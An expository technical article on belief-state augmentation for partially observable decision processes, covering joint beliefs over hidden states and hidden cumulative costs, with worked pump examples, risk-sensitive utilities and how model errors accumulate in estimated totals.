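# Belief-State Augmentation for Objectives That Depend on Hidden Variables

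## Hidden states, objectives with memory, and beliefs

Belief-state augmentation is a technique for making sequential decisions under uncertainty. It applies when an agent (any program or controller that picks actions one after another) has an objective that depends on a running quantity it cannot observe directly, such as the damage it has done so far or how much of a task it has finished. For instance, a controller may have to keep the total wear on a machine under a limit without a gauge for wear. The technique computes a probability distribution over the unknown quantity from the agent's past actions and the signals it received in return, and the agent uses that distribution to choose its next action.

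Belief-state augmentation combines two older ideas. The first is the control of systems with hidden states, which goes back to operations research in the 1960s and 1970s. The second is adding a memory of the past to the state whenever the objective depends on the past.

### States, signals and histories

The basic model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a cost $c(s,a)$ for each action in each state (a reward is a cost with the sign flipped). "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't affect the probability of the next state or the expected cost. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an MDP the agent sees the state, and it can minimize expected total cost by choosing actions based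 only on the current state and the number of steps left. Dynamic programming finds such a policy by working backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the minimum, over all actions, of the immediate cost plus the expected value of the next state.

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by adding to an MDP a set of signals and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of signal $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Its example is a robot in an office building that sometimes overshoots its turns and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. If the robot reacts only to its latest signal, it does the same thing at every junction that looks the same, so it needs memory to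 navigate well.

What it can remember is the observable history, the sequence of its own actions and the signals it has received:

$$h_t = (a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

A policy for a POMDP may use all of $h_t$ and nothing else. The agent knows the cost function but not the cost it has just incurred, because that cost depends on a state it cannot see. Krishnamurthy (2015) notes this in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* and adds that the agent can estimate the cost from its signals.

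### The belief and its update

Histories are awkward to plan with because they keep growing. With two actions and two signals there are already more than a million of them after ten steps. The belief is a summary of fixed length: the probability of each state given the observable history, $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. The agent starts from a known prior $b_0$ and, after each action $a$ and signal $o$, applies Bayes' rule:

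$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum applies the dynamics to the old belief to give a predicted probability for each current state. Multiplying by $O(s',a,o)$ then gives more weight to the states that make the signal likely, and dividing by the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells and the goal in the third. The robot recognises the goal when it stands on it, but the other three cells look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a robot that runs into an end wall stays put. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the non-goal cells, moves east, and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives cell 1 a probability of 0.067 (a failed move from cell 1 or cell 2) and cells 2 and 4 a probability of 0.3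 each. The remaining third is assigned to the goal, which the observation rules out. Rescaling gives a belief of 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 for the four cells. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736, so the robot has learned a good deal about its position from two observations that seem uninformative.

The belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, which means that if the agent has computed it correctly, no further detail about the past adds information about the current state. A single best guess does not have this property. For example, it may be sensible for a lost robot to look for a landmark, but a best guess of its position does not include the fact that it is lost.

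### An MDP over beliefs

Suppose the agent holds belief $b$ and takes action $a$. Signal $o$ then arrives with probability $\Pr(o \mid a,b)$, and the update fixes the next belief, which can be written $b^{a,o}$. So the odds of the next belief depend only on the current belief and the action, which is the Markov property again, one level up. To complete the new MDP it needs a cost, and the natural choice is the belief-averaged cost

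$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,c(s,a).$$

As Kaelbling and colleagues note, the agent appears to collect rewards merely for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the agent cannot choose what it believes. The update follows from a correct model of the world, so $b(s)$ is the true probability of being in $s$ given the history, and $\rho$ is the true expected cost. If $T$ or $O$ is wrong, the agent can be rewarded for falsely believing that it is in a good state.

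Krishnamurthy gives the derivation in two lines:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_t c(s_t,a_t) \;=\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[c(s_t,a_t)\mid h_t\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\sum_t \sum_s b_t(s)\,c(s,a_t).$$

The first equality takes the expectation in two stages, term by term. The second holds because the history fixes the action, which leaves only the state uncertain. Both moves need an objective that is the expectation of a sum. Given that, dynamic programming runs on beliefs exactly as it ran on states, with $V_k(b)$ for the lowest expected cost over $k$ remaining steps:

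$$V_k(b) = \min_a \Big\{ \rho(b,a) + \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V_{k-1}(b^{a,o}) \Big\}.$$

The second term gives value to an action that yields no immediate reward but produces an informative signal, so the agent needs no separate rule for choosing between gathering information and acting on it.

The usual first reference for this reduction is Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Yuškevič's *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information to a problem with complete information* (1976) extended the reduction to general (Borel) state and action spaces, which can be continuous as well as finite.

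The new MDP is hard to solve because it has a continuum of states. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* shows that with finitely many steps left, the optimal payoff is a piecewise-linear function of the state probabilities, so a finite list of vectors represents it exactly. By Krishnamurthy's count, however, one backward step can turn $n$ vectors into as many as $|A|\,n^{|\Omega|}$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|\Omega|$ is the number of signals. With two actions and two signals, a single vector can become 2, then 8, then 128, then 32,768, before pruning vectors that are nowhere the best. The finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. For runs without a fixed end, some natural questions are undecidable.

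### Objectives that refer to the past

So far every cost has belonged to a single step, but many objectives also depend on what happened earlier. A robot's reward for entering an office may depend on whether it picked up coffee first, and whether a controller may take one more risky action may depend on the damage already done. Such an objective depends on a quantity determined by past events, such as progress, harm so far or budget left, which we call a tracker. The objective is not Markov in the state alone, but it is Markov in the pair (state, tracker) if the tracker holds everything about the past that the objective depends on. An agent that can see both can then plan on the pair as on any other MDP.

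For progress on a task, the usual tracker is the state of a reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define as a finite automaton that takes in events and pays out reward according to the progress made. A labelling function $L(s,a,s')$ lists the events that hold at each step. Their coffee task needs two working states. The machine waits in $u_0$ until the robot reaches the coffee, then moves to $u_1$; from $u_1$, reaching the office pays 1 and ends the task. If the robot steps on one of the decorations in the building, the task ends with no reward. The same step through the same office door therefore pays 1 from $u_1$ and nothing from $u_0$. On pairs, the transition probability is

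$$p'\big((s',u') \mid (s,u),a\big) = T(s,a,s') \quad\text{if } u' = \delta_u\big(u, L(s,a,s')\big), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

where $\delta_u$ is the machine's transition rule. The machine adds no chance of its own; it just follows the events. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that any policy on the pairs earns the same expected return in this ordinary MDP as in the original task. The construction is still the standard one: *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) builds the same product and defines its policies on the pairs that the agent can actually reach.

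A finite automaton has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an unbounded count, such as the number of visits to a room. Harm so far is often such a count or a sum of real numbers, and in those cases the tracker is the number itself. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that must keep their accumulated cost within a budget $B$ at every moment, with probability 1. They prove that policies without access to the past costs can be arbitrarily bad, even with one state, two actions and two steps. We can build an example of that size with a budget of 1 and a first step that costs 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. In the second step the agent can rest, which costs 0 and earns 0, or work, which costs 1 and earns 100. An agent that saw the first cost works whenever it was 0 and earns 50 on average, while an agent that did not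 see it has to rest every time and earns nothing.

Their remedy is to plan on pairs $(s,\bar c)$ of state and cumulative cost, allowing in each pair only actions that cannot take the total over the budget from there. They build the set of pairs forwards from $(s_0, 0)$, adding only totals that those actions can reach, so the set stays finite when each action has finitely many possible costs. Any ordinary planning or learning method then applies. Even when the agent observes everything, the number of distinct totals can become very large, and the problem is NP-hard because it includes the knapsack problem (each step offers an item, with its cost as the weight and its reward as the value).

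Discounting calls for a small adjustment. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, pair the state with a "stock" that evolves as

$$c_{t+1} = \frac{c_t + r_{t+1}}{\gamma},$$

where $r_{t+1}$ is the latest reward and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$ this is a plain running total. With $\gamma < 1$, the division restates past rewards in today's units, and the result is an identity: the initial stock plus the whole discounted return from time 0 equals $\gamma^t$ times the sum of the current stock and the return still to come. An agent that knows its stock therefore knows how any future would complete the total. That is enough for objectives which the bare state cannot support, among them conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst given fraction of cases, so long as the factor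 $\gamma^t$ does not change which outcomes the objective prefers. In one demonstration the authors trained a single agent on the Atari game Pong and used the stock to tell it which final score to aim for; the one agent could reach various scores across a range.

In both of these papers, the agent observes the cost or reward, so it can always compute the running total.

### Two pumps

A small example with two pumps shows what happens when the total is uncertain. Machine maintenance has illustrated POMDPs since *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. In Krishnamurthy's version, a machine is either new or worn, the quality of its products gives partial evidence of its condition, and the controller decides at each step whether to keep it or pay for a replacement. The two-pump example is simpler.

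Each pump starts out faulty with probability 0.5 and is otherwise sound. Every run while the pump is faulty adds one unit of harm that nobody sees, such as leaked fluid. Pump A's condition never changes, while pump B switches between faulty and sound after every run. Two runs then go as follows.

| Pump | Condition at the start | Harm in run 1 | Harm in run 2 | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | faulty | 1 | 1 | 2 |
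| A | sound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | faulty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | sound | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Pump A causes a harm of 2 or 0 with equal chance, while Pump B always causes a harm of 1, so both average 1. The MDP over beliefs also assigns each pump a total cost of 1, because the probability of a fault is 0.5 before each run in either pump, which makes the belief-averaged cost 0.5 per run.

In some versions of the example the pump also has an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.8 after a faulty run and 0.2 after a sound one. One alarm moves the probability that the run was faulty from 0.5 to

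$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

For pump A, that is also the probability of a fault now. Pump B has since switched state, so its probability of a fault now is 0.2. (In the update formula, $O$ refers to the state after the action. If pump B is sound after a run, it must have been faulty during the run, so the probability of an alarm is 0.8.) If a second run sets off the alarm again, the belief in a fault rises to about 0.94 for pump A. For pump B it returns to 0.5, because two alarms in a row are equally likely whether the pump began faulty or sound.

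### When the history fixes the tracker

How much of the visible construction survives in a POMDP depends on what the observable history tells the agent about the tracker.

The easiest case is one where the agent can observe the tracker. If the pump has a gauge that displays total harm, the agent can read the tracker even though the fault stays hidden. The gauge also provides information about the fault, since a reading of 1 after the first run means the pump was faulty during that run. The belief update should therefore include cost readings, like any other signal. *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations* considers how to maximise the probability that cumulative cost stays within a threshold. It treats problems with and without cost readings separately and finds that the readings make a difference in its experiments. According to its abstract, earlier work on POMDPs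 had not drawn this distinction.

An agent can also compute some trackers that it does not observe. It can count how many times it has run the pump, and it can work out the electricity used if every run draws the same amount. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (2015) states the general condition. Suppose the state has a part $x$ that the agent sees and a part $y$ that it does not. If the cost of a step depends only on $x$ and the action, so that $c(x,y,a) = c(x,a)$, the agent can always compute the accumulated cost. It then needs its belief over $y$ and one ordinary number for that cost. For example, an agent with a quota of five pump runs plans on the pair (belief about the fault, runs used), and it always knows how much of the quota is left.

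The hard case is a hidden tracker, whose value the observable history does not determine. The main example is the total harm from pump A when there is no gauge. Each increment of harm depends on the fault, so an agent that is uncertain about the fault is also uncertain about the total. Progress on a task can also be hidden if the agent makes errors in detecting events. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has to judge from obstructed sensors whether a pedestrian is crossing.

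Increments that depend on the hidden state make a hidden tracker possible, but whether the tracker is hidden depends on how those increments add up along the histories that could have happened. Pump B's increments depend on the fault just as pump A's do, and after one run the agent cannot tell whether the harm is 0 or 1. After two runs, however, the harm is certainly 1, and after any even number $n$ of runs it is $n/2$, whether or not the alarm sounds. The agent then knows the total exactly while knowing nothing about the fault.

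The belief about the fault does not track the total harm. Without the alarm, this belief is 0.5 for both pumps at the start, after one run and after two. Yet after two runs, the total harm is equally likely to be 0 or 2 in one pump and is certain to be 1 in the other. The pumps differ in how harm in the first run is correlated with harm in the second. To carry that information forward, the agent needs a joint belief, which is a distribution over pairs of hidden state and tracker value.

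## Computing a joint belief over the hidden state and the hidden total

In *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Nicole Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder show how to compute a joint belief and plan with it. In their model the agent sees one part of the state, $x$, but not the other, $y$. After action $a$ the pair moves to $(x',y')$ with probability $q(x',y'\mid x,y,a)$, and the step costs $c(x,y,a)$, which can depend on the hidden part. The signals of an ordinary POMDP are included in $x$. For a pump with an alarm, $x$ records whether the alarm sounded after the last run, and $y$ is the pump's condition.

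The agent minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,U\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\gamma^k\, c(x_k,y_k,a_k)\Big)\Big],$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $U$ is an increasing function that converts a total cost into a measure of how bad the outcome is. If $U$ is a straight line, this is the ordinary expected cost. If $U$ is convex, each extra unit of cost matters more than the one before, which makes the agent risk-averse. With $U(\tau)=\tau^2$, two runs of pump A score 2 on average (half of $2^2$), and two runs of pump B score 1. The certainty equivalent $U^{-1}(\mathbb{E}\,U)$ turns such a score back into a cost: it is the sure cost that the agent would find exactly as bad as the gamble. For pump A it is $\sqrt 2\approx 1.41$ and for pump B it is 1, although both pumps cause an average harm of 1. As a rule of thumb, the certainty equivalent is the mean plus the variance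 times $U''/2U'$. The rule gives 1.5 for pump A, so it is a little off here.

The belief-averaged cost doesn't help with such an objective, because its derivation assumed that the objective was the expectation of a sum, and $U$ of a sum is not a sum unless $U$ is linear. An agent that could see everything would use the state and the running total to plan. Since this agent sees neither $y$ nor the total, Bäuerle and Rieder give it a joint probability distribution over both.

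### The update, term by term

Write $\mu(y,\tau)$ for the probability that the hidden state is $y$ and the total so far is $\tau$. Before the first step, $\mu$ is the prior over $y$ with all its weight on a total of 0. For finitely many states, the updating operator of Bäuerle and Rieder takes action $a$ and the newly visible $x'$ and returns

$$\mu'(y',\tau')=\frac{\sum_{y} q(x',y'\mid x,y,a)\;\mu\big(y,\;\tau'-z\,c(x,y,a)\big)}{\sum_{y} q^X(x'\mid x,y,a)\;\mu^Y(y)}.$$

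The number $z$ is the discount factor so far, $\gamma^n$ after $n$ steps, so the latest step adds $z\,c(x,y,a)$ to the total. If the total is now $\tau'$ and the step was taken from hidden state $y$, the total before the step was $\tau'-z\,c(x,y,a)$, so $\mu$ is evaluated at that earlier total. The update therefore shifts each hidden state's share of the probability to totals that are higher by that state's discounted cost. The factor $q$ takes the place of $T$ and $O$ in the ordinary belief update.

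In the denominator, $q^X$ is $q$ summed over $y'$, and $\mu^Y$ is the ordinary belief, obtained by summing $\mu$ over the totals. The denominator is therefore the probability of seeing $x'$. The total doesn't appear in it because the total doesn't affect what the agent sees.

Bäuerle and Rieder prove by induction that $\mu'$ is the true conditional distribution of the hidden state and the total, given the observable history. This holds for every policy, so the agent can run the same update however it chooses its actions. Summing $\mu'$ over the totals gives the ordinary updated belief, so the agent doesn't need to store that belief separately.

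### Why two separate distributions are not enough

Storing separate distributions for the hidden state and the total would take less memory, but it would lose the relationship between them, as the pumps show. Both pumps start with probability 0.5 on (faulty, 0) and 0.5 on (sound, 0). During the first run, the total rises to 1 if the pump is faulty and stays at 0 if it is sound. Pump A then keeps its condition, while pump B switches to the other one.

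If the alarm stays silent, we also multiply each probability by the chance of silence, which is 0.2 after a faulty run and 0.8 after a sound one. The two probabilities of 0.5 become 0.1 and 0.4, and dividing by their sum gives 0.2 for a faulty run and 0.8 for a sound one.

| Pump | Alarm | Joint belief after one run | Faulty now | Total is 1 | A second run takes the total above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
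| A | none | (faulty, 1): 0.5; (sound, 0): 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | none | (sound, 1): 0.5; (faulty, 0): 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | silent | (faulty, 1): 0.2; (sound, 0): 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | silent | (sound, 1): 0.2; (faulty, 0): 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

Without an alarm, the separate distributions don't distinguish between the pumps. Each pump is faulty with probability 0.5, and one unit of harm has been done so far with probability 0.5. Yet if the agent must keep total harm at or below 1, a second run exceeds that limit with probability 0.5 using pump A and never using pump B. An agent that treated the two distributions as independent would compute a risk of $0.5\times0.5=0.25$ for both pumps.

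After a silent alarm, the same shortcut gets the ranking wrong. It gives pump A a risk of $0.2\times 0.2=0.04$ and pump B a risk of $0.8\times0.2=0.16$, but the true risks are 0.2 and 0. Pump B is probably faulty and will probably leak on the next run, but it can only leak if it hasn't already leaked.

### Planning on joint beliefs

The joint belief turns the problem into an ordinary MDP whose state is the triple $(x,\mu,z)$: the visible part, the joint belief and the discount factor so far. The agent knows all three. Given an action, the next visible part $x'$ is drawn with the probability in the denominator above, the update determines $\mu'$, and $z$ becomes $\gamma z$. If there is no discounting, $z$ is always 1 and the agent can ignore it.

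Every step in this MDP costs nothing. The agent pays only at the end, and what it pays is the expected utility of the total under its final joint belief:

$$V_0(x,\mu,z)=\sum_{y,\tau}U(\tau)\,\mu(y,\tau).$$

The costs along the way haven't disappeared, because the update adds them to the totals inside $\mu$. Charging for them at each step as well would count them twice. With $n+1$ steps left, the value is

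$$V_{n+1}(x,\mu,z)=\min_a\sum_{x'}\Pr(x'\mid x,\mu,a)\;V_n(x',\mu',\gamma z),$$

where $\mu'$ is the updated joint belief for that $a$ and $x'$.

For example, suppose that $U(\tau)=\tau^2$, where lower scores are better, and that pump A has just completed its first run. For the second run, the agent can use pump A again or rent a pump that leaks exactly 0.5 units. If the alarm was silent, using pump A again leads to a total of 2 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0, which scores $0.2\times4=0.8$. Renting leads to 1.5 or 0.5, which scores $0.2\times2.25+0.8\times0.25=0.65$. The agent should rent, even though the rented pump adds 0.5 units of harm and pump A would add only 0.2 on average, because pump A leaks again only if it has already leaked. If the alarm sounded, the scores are 3.2 for pump A and 1.85 for renting, so the agent should rent then too. The two signals are equally likely, so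 the value before the signal is 1.25.

With pump B, a second run always brings the total to 1 and scores 1. Renting still scores 0.65 after silence and 1.85 after an alarm. So the agent should rent after silence and run pump B again after an alarm, for a value of 0.825.

Learning methods that improve with feedback at every step are awkward to use when the cost arrives only at the end. For an agent that can see its running totals, Laschos, Seidel and Obermayer (2019), in *Multivariate Utility Optimization*, address this by writing the final utility as a sum of changes, $U(\tau_k)-U(\tau_{k-1})$, and counting each change as a cost when it happens. The same rearrangement works with a joint belief if the agent uses the expected change as the cost at each step.

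### What the theorems cover

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that, for a finite number of steps, the recursion above gives the optimal value and a best action exists for every triple. The resulting policy is optimal among all policies that use the observable history, so the agent needs to remember only the current triple.

Their results for endless runs require discounting and a $U$ that is either convex or concave. The value function is then the only solution of $V=\min_a\sum_{x'}\Pr(x'\mid x,\mu,a)\,V$ that lies between two bounds, one assuming the lowest possible cost at every future step and the other the highest. Value iteration converges to it from either bound. A single decision function is enough for the whole run, but it still takes $\gamma^n$ as an input. Late in a run, the remaining costs are small compared with the accumulated total, so the agent may act differently than it did earlier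 with the same $x$ and $\mu$. Laschos and colleagues proved convergence without requiring $U$ to be convex or concave, again for agents that can see their running totals.

The theorems assume that $U$ is continuous and strictly increasing, that the available actions form compact sets which vary suitably with $x$, and that costs and transition densities are continuous. They also assume that every cost lies between two positive constants. Finite problems automatically satisfy the conditions on actions and continuity, but the pumps violate the condition on costs because a sound run causes no harm and so has zero cost. With a fixed number $N$ of undiscounted runs, this can be fixed without changing the problem by adding 1 to the cost of each run and subtracting $N$ from the total before applying $U$.

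A hard cap departs further from the theorems' assumptions. Its utility is 0 up to the cap and 1 above it, which is neither continuous nor strictly increasing, so the theorems as stated don't cover it. But a finite problem with a fixed number of steps has only finitely many histories, so a best action always exists and the backward recursion works for any $U$. Continuity matters when the states or actions are continuous, or when the run has no end.

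Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham treat the step function directly in *Solving Risk-Sensitive POMDPs With and Without Cost Observations*. When costs are invisible, their belief is a distribution over pairs of state and remaining budget. This is $\mu$ with the total counted downwards, so the update subtracts each cost, whereas Bäuerle and Rieder add it. For planning, they extend Marecki and Varakantham's functional value iteration. An ordinary POMDP algorithm stores vectors that hold an expected cost for each hidden state. Functional value iteration instead stores, for each hidden state, a function that maps the remaining budget to the probability of reaching the goal before the budget runs out. For a hard cap this function is piecewise constant, so a short list of breakpoints describes it. Hou and colleagues also search forwards from the initial belief, visiting only the joint beliefs that can arise.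 They show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so neither method can be expected to run fast in the worst case.

The joint belief can also become large. If each step costs 0 or 1, there are at most $n+1$ possible totals after $n$ steps, so the agent stores at most $n+1$ numbers for each hidden state. With arbitrary real costs, every sequence of hidden states can produce a different total, so the number of possible totals can grow exponentially in $n$. In practice one would round the totals to a grid, which introduces a small error at every step.

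### When a smaller summary is enough

The agent doesn't need a joint belief if the cost is independent of the hidden state, since it can then compute the total. The joint belief is also simpler when the hidden state is an unknown constant. Bäuerle and Rieder's worked example is a house sale in which offers are drawn from a distribution with an unknown parameter $\theta$. Each period of waiting costs $c_\theta$, which the seller cannot observe. They prove that the best policy is to accept the first offer above a "reservation level", which depends on the seller's joint belief and the time left. The total cost after $n$ periods is $n\,c_\theta$, so the belief about $\theta$ and the number of periods determine the joint belief. Pump A has the same structure, because its total is $n$ if the pump is faulty and 0 if it is sound.

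The most useful special case is exponential utility, $U(\tau)=\frac1\lambda e^{\lambda\tau}$ with $\lambda\neq0$. An exponential turns sums into products,

$$e^{\lambda(\text{past}+\text{future})}=e^{\lambda\,\text{past}}\times e^{\lambda\,\text{future}},$$

so the past enters only as a factor. Instead of recording which totals go with each hidden state, the agent can multiply the probability of the hidden state by the average of that factor. The resulting weighted measure is

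$$\hat\mu(y)\;\propto\;\sum_\tau e^{\lambda\tau}\mu(y,\tau),$$

and it has its own update, which never needs $\mu$:

$$\hat\mu'(y')\;\propto\;\sum_y e^{\lambda z\,c(x,y,a)}\,q(x',y'\mid x,y,a)\,\hat\mu(y).$$

This is the ordinary belief update with an extra weight for the cost of the latest step. It needs one number per hidden state, however long the run is.

For the pumps, we set $\lambda=\ln 2$, so that each unit of harm doubles the weight, and leave the measure unnormalised. Both pumps start with a weight of 0.5 on faulty and 0.5 on sound. In pump A, the faulty weight doubles in each run and stays on faulty, growing from 0.5 to 1 and then to 2. Adding the 0.5 on sound gives a final sum of 2.5. In pump B, the first run doubles the faulty weight to 1 and moves it to sound, while the old sound weight of 0.5 moves to faulty. The second run doubles the new faulty weight to 1, so the final sum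 is 2. These sums are the expected values of $2^\tau$, which can also be calculated directly as $0.5\times4+0.5\times1=2.5$ for pump A and $2^1=2$ for pump B.

After the first run, the ordinary belief that the pump is faulty is 0.5 for both pumps, but the weighted measure puts two thirds of its mass on faulty for pump A and one third for pump B. The weighted measure gives extra weight to hidden states that tend to go with a high total, so it retains the correlation that the ordinary belief loses. It is therefore not the probability of a fault, which is still 0.5.

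Earlier papers called this measure the information state. They derived it by a change of measure, calculating in an artificial model where the signals carry no information and then correcting with weights. Bäuerle and Rieder derive it directly from the joint belief, which also explains what the measure means.

The weighted measure can evaluate only one exponential utility. For example, a total that is certainly 1 has the same average weight, 2, as a total that is 0 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3, but only the second can exceed a cap of 1. Other utilities allow less simplification. For a power utility, $U(\tau)=\frac1\lambda\tau^\lambda$, the agent still needs the full joint belief but can drop $z$ from the state by dividing the total by the discount factor at each step, as in the "stock" of Ávila Pires and colleagues.

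Laschos and colleagues extend the exponential method to utilities of the form

$$U(\tau)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(\lambda_i)\,e^{\lambda_i\tau},\qquad w_i>0,$$

for problems with a finite horizon and finitely many states, signals and actions. The agent keeps one weighted measure for each exponential. With a single exponential it can normalise the measure and forget the overall mass, because that mass multiplies every possible future equally. With several exponentials, the masses grow at different rates and their relative size affects which action is best. The agent therefore keeps a running account for each one: the logarithm of its mass, divided by $\lambda_i$. It can compute all of these accounts from the observable history. In effect, the method replaces one hidden total with several visible ones, and a utility function of several variables combines them at the end.

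With 10 hidden states and a grid of 1,000 totals, the joint belief has 10,000 entries, whereas three exponentials need only 30 entries and three running accounts.

A sum of exponentials can also approximate another utility. If the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ over the range of possible totals, a policy that is optimal for the approximation is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best for the original. (Laschos and colleagues give the same $2\varepsilon$ for policies that are only $\varepsilon$-optimal for the approximation, but there the errors seem to add up to $3\varepsilon$.) However, the weights $w_i$ are positive, so the slope of such a $U$ is a convex function of the total. The utility for a cap in the middle of the range is flat except for one jump, and no function with a convex slope comes close to that shape. For caps, the agent generally has to store the distribution of the total.

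### Why errors stay in the total

All of this assumes that the agent's model and starting belief are correct. When either is wrong, the hidden-state and hidden-total parts of the joint belief behave very differently.

A third pump, C, has no alarm, and its condition switches with probability 0.1 after each run. If $b$ is the probability of a fault before a run, the probability afterwards is $0.1+0.8b$. Suppose the correct starting probability is 0.5 but the agent starts at 0.9. The error of 0.4 in its belief about the fault shrinks by a fifth with every run, even without any signal, and is below 0.005 after 20 runs. The error in the expected total grows, because the agent overestimates the harm of the first run by 0.4, of the second by 0.32, of the third by 0.256, and so on. These errors add up to 2 units in the long run, and nothing later removes them.

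An alarm would help with the first few runs, but it affects the agent's belief about the total only indirectly. Suppose two pairs in the joint belief have the same hidden state and different totals. The update multiplies both probabilities by the same likelihood, whatever the signal, so the signal doesn't shift any probability from one total to the other. A signal can change the agent's belief about the total only by changing its belief about the current hidden state, and only to the extent that the two are correlated. In pump A, the correlation never fades, because the present fault is also the fault in every past run, so each new alarm revises the estimate of the whole total. In pump C, the present condition is almost unrelated to the condition 50 steps ago, so a new alarm barely changes the agent's estimate of the harm in that run.

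A wrong starting belief adds a limited error to the estimated total, but a wrong transition probability adds a little more error at every step. Suppose pump D is faulty in each run with probability 0.52, independently of all other runs, and its alarm is as reliable as before. The agent believes the probability is 0.5, so it puts the expected harm of the run at 0.8 after an alarm and 0.2 after silence. Since the alarm sounds in 51.2 percent of runs, these estimates average 0.507, while the true average is 0.52. Updating on the alarm corrects about a third of the mistake, but the remaining 0.0128 per run accumulates, and after 10,000 runs the agent underestimates the total by 128 units on average.

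The agent can't detect this bias from its joint belief. It calculates that the harm has a variance of 0.16 per run, so after 10,000 runs its distribution for the total has a standard deviation of 40. The true total is typically about three standard deviations from the agent's estimate. Measured in standard deviations, this gap widens with more runs, because the bias grows in proportion to the number of runs and the standard deviation only with its square root.

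One remedy is to treat the uncertain probability as part of the hidden state, which the model of Bäuerle and Rieder allows. The agent then learns the fault rate from the frequency of alarms, and because the rate is correlated with the harm in every past run, learning it also corrects the old estimates. This works only if the agent can tell from the signals which assumption is wrong. An alarm frequency of 51.2 percent fits a fault rate of 0.52 if the alarm behaves as assumed, but it fits a fault rate of 0.5 equally well if the false-alarm rate is 0.224 instead of 0.2. Over 10,000 runs, the two explanations differ by 200 units of harm, and observing more alarms cannot distinguish between them.

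To separate them, the agent needs information about the harm or the fault itself. One source is an inspection after the event that shows what condition the pump was in. *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) builds such hindsight observations into the learning process, on the grounds that reinforcement learning in general POMDPs is intractable without some help of this kind. Another source is a signal that depends on the total. If someone reads an exact harm gauge on pump D every 100 runs, the average error never exceeds 1.28 units, because each reading resets the accumulated error to zero. Even a very coarse signal removes some errors. Hou and colleagues assume that an agent which cannot see its costs still notices when the total has passed the threshold, as a driver notices an empty battery. Until then, the agent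 can rule out every pair whose total is above the threshold.

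## When averaging over the belief is enough, and when it hides the risk

A joint belief can be large, so it helps to know when the agent can do without one. If the objective is an expected sum of costs, belief-averaged costs are enough. For other expected utilities, the agent can still average over what it cannot see, but it has to average the utility instead of the cost. For risk measures such as CVaR, replacing the real costs with belief-averaged costs changes the objective, sometimes enough to make a dangerous plan look safe.

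### Expected utilities

Let $\xi$ be the whole trajectory of a run, including the hidden states, and let $f(\xi)$ be any utility with a finite expectation. Several trajectories can produce the same observable history $h$. Grouping them by history gives

$$\mathbb{E}^\pi[f(\xi)]=\sum_h P^\pi(h)\sum_\xi P(\xi\mid h)\,f(\xi)=\mathbb{E}^\pi[g(h)],\qquad g(h)=\mathbb{E}[f(\xi)\mid h].$$

This is the law of total expectation. Planning also requires $g$ to be the same function under every policy $\pi$, and it is, because the policy's contribution cancels. A trajectory's probability is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the world's responses. The choice probabilities depend only on the history, so they are the same for all trajectories in a group and cancel when we divide by the group's total probability. Under every policy, an agent that receives $g(h)$ at the end of the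 run therefore has the same expected utility as one that receives $f(\xi)$. In *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Bäuerle and Rieder prove this identity for any bounded function of the observable history, the current hidden state and the hidden total, and use it to show that their joint belief is correct.

The ordinary belief is enough for a sum of costs because the law applies to each term separately, as in the first section's derivation of the belief-averaged cost.

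Most other utilities don't split into steps. Suppose the agent runs pump A twice, hears whether the alarm sounds each time, and wants to minimise the expected square of total harm. The total is 2 if the pump is faulty and 0 otherwise, so $g$ is four times the probability of a fault. It is 3.76 after two alarms, 2 after one alarm and one silence, and 0.24 after two silences. These cases have probabilities 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, so the average is 2, the same score as in the previous section. An agent that squared its expected total instead of averaging the squares would get an average of 1.53.

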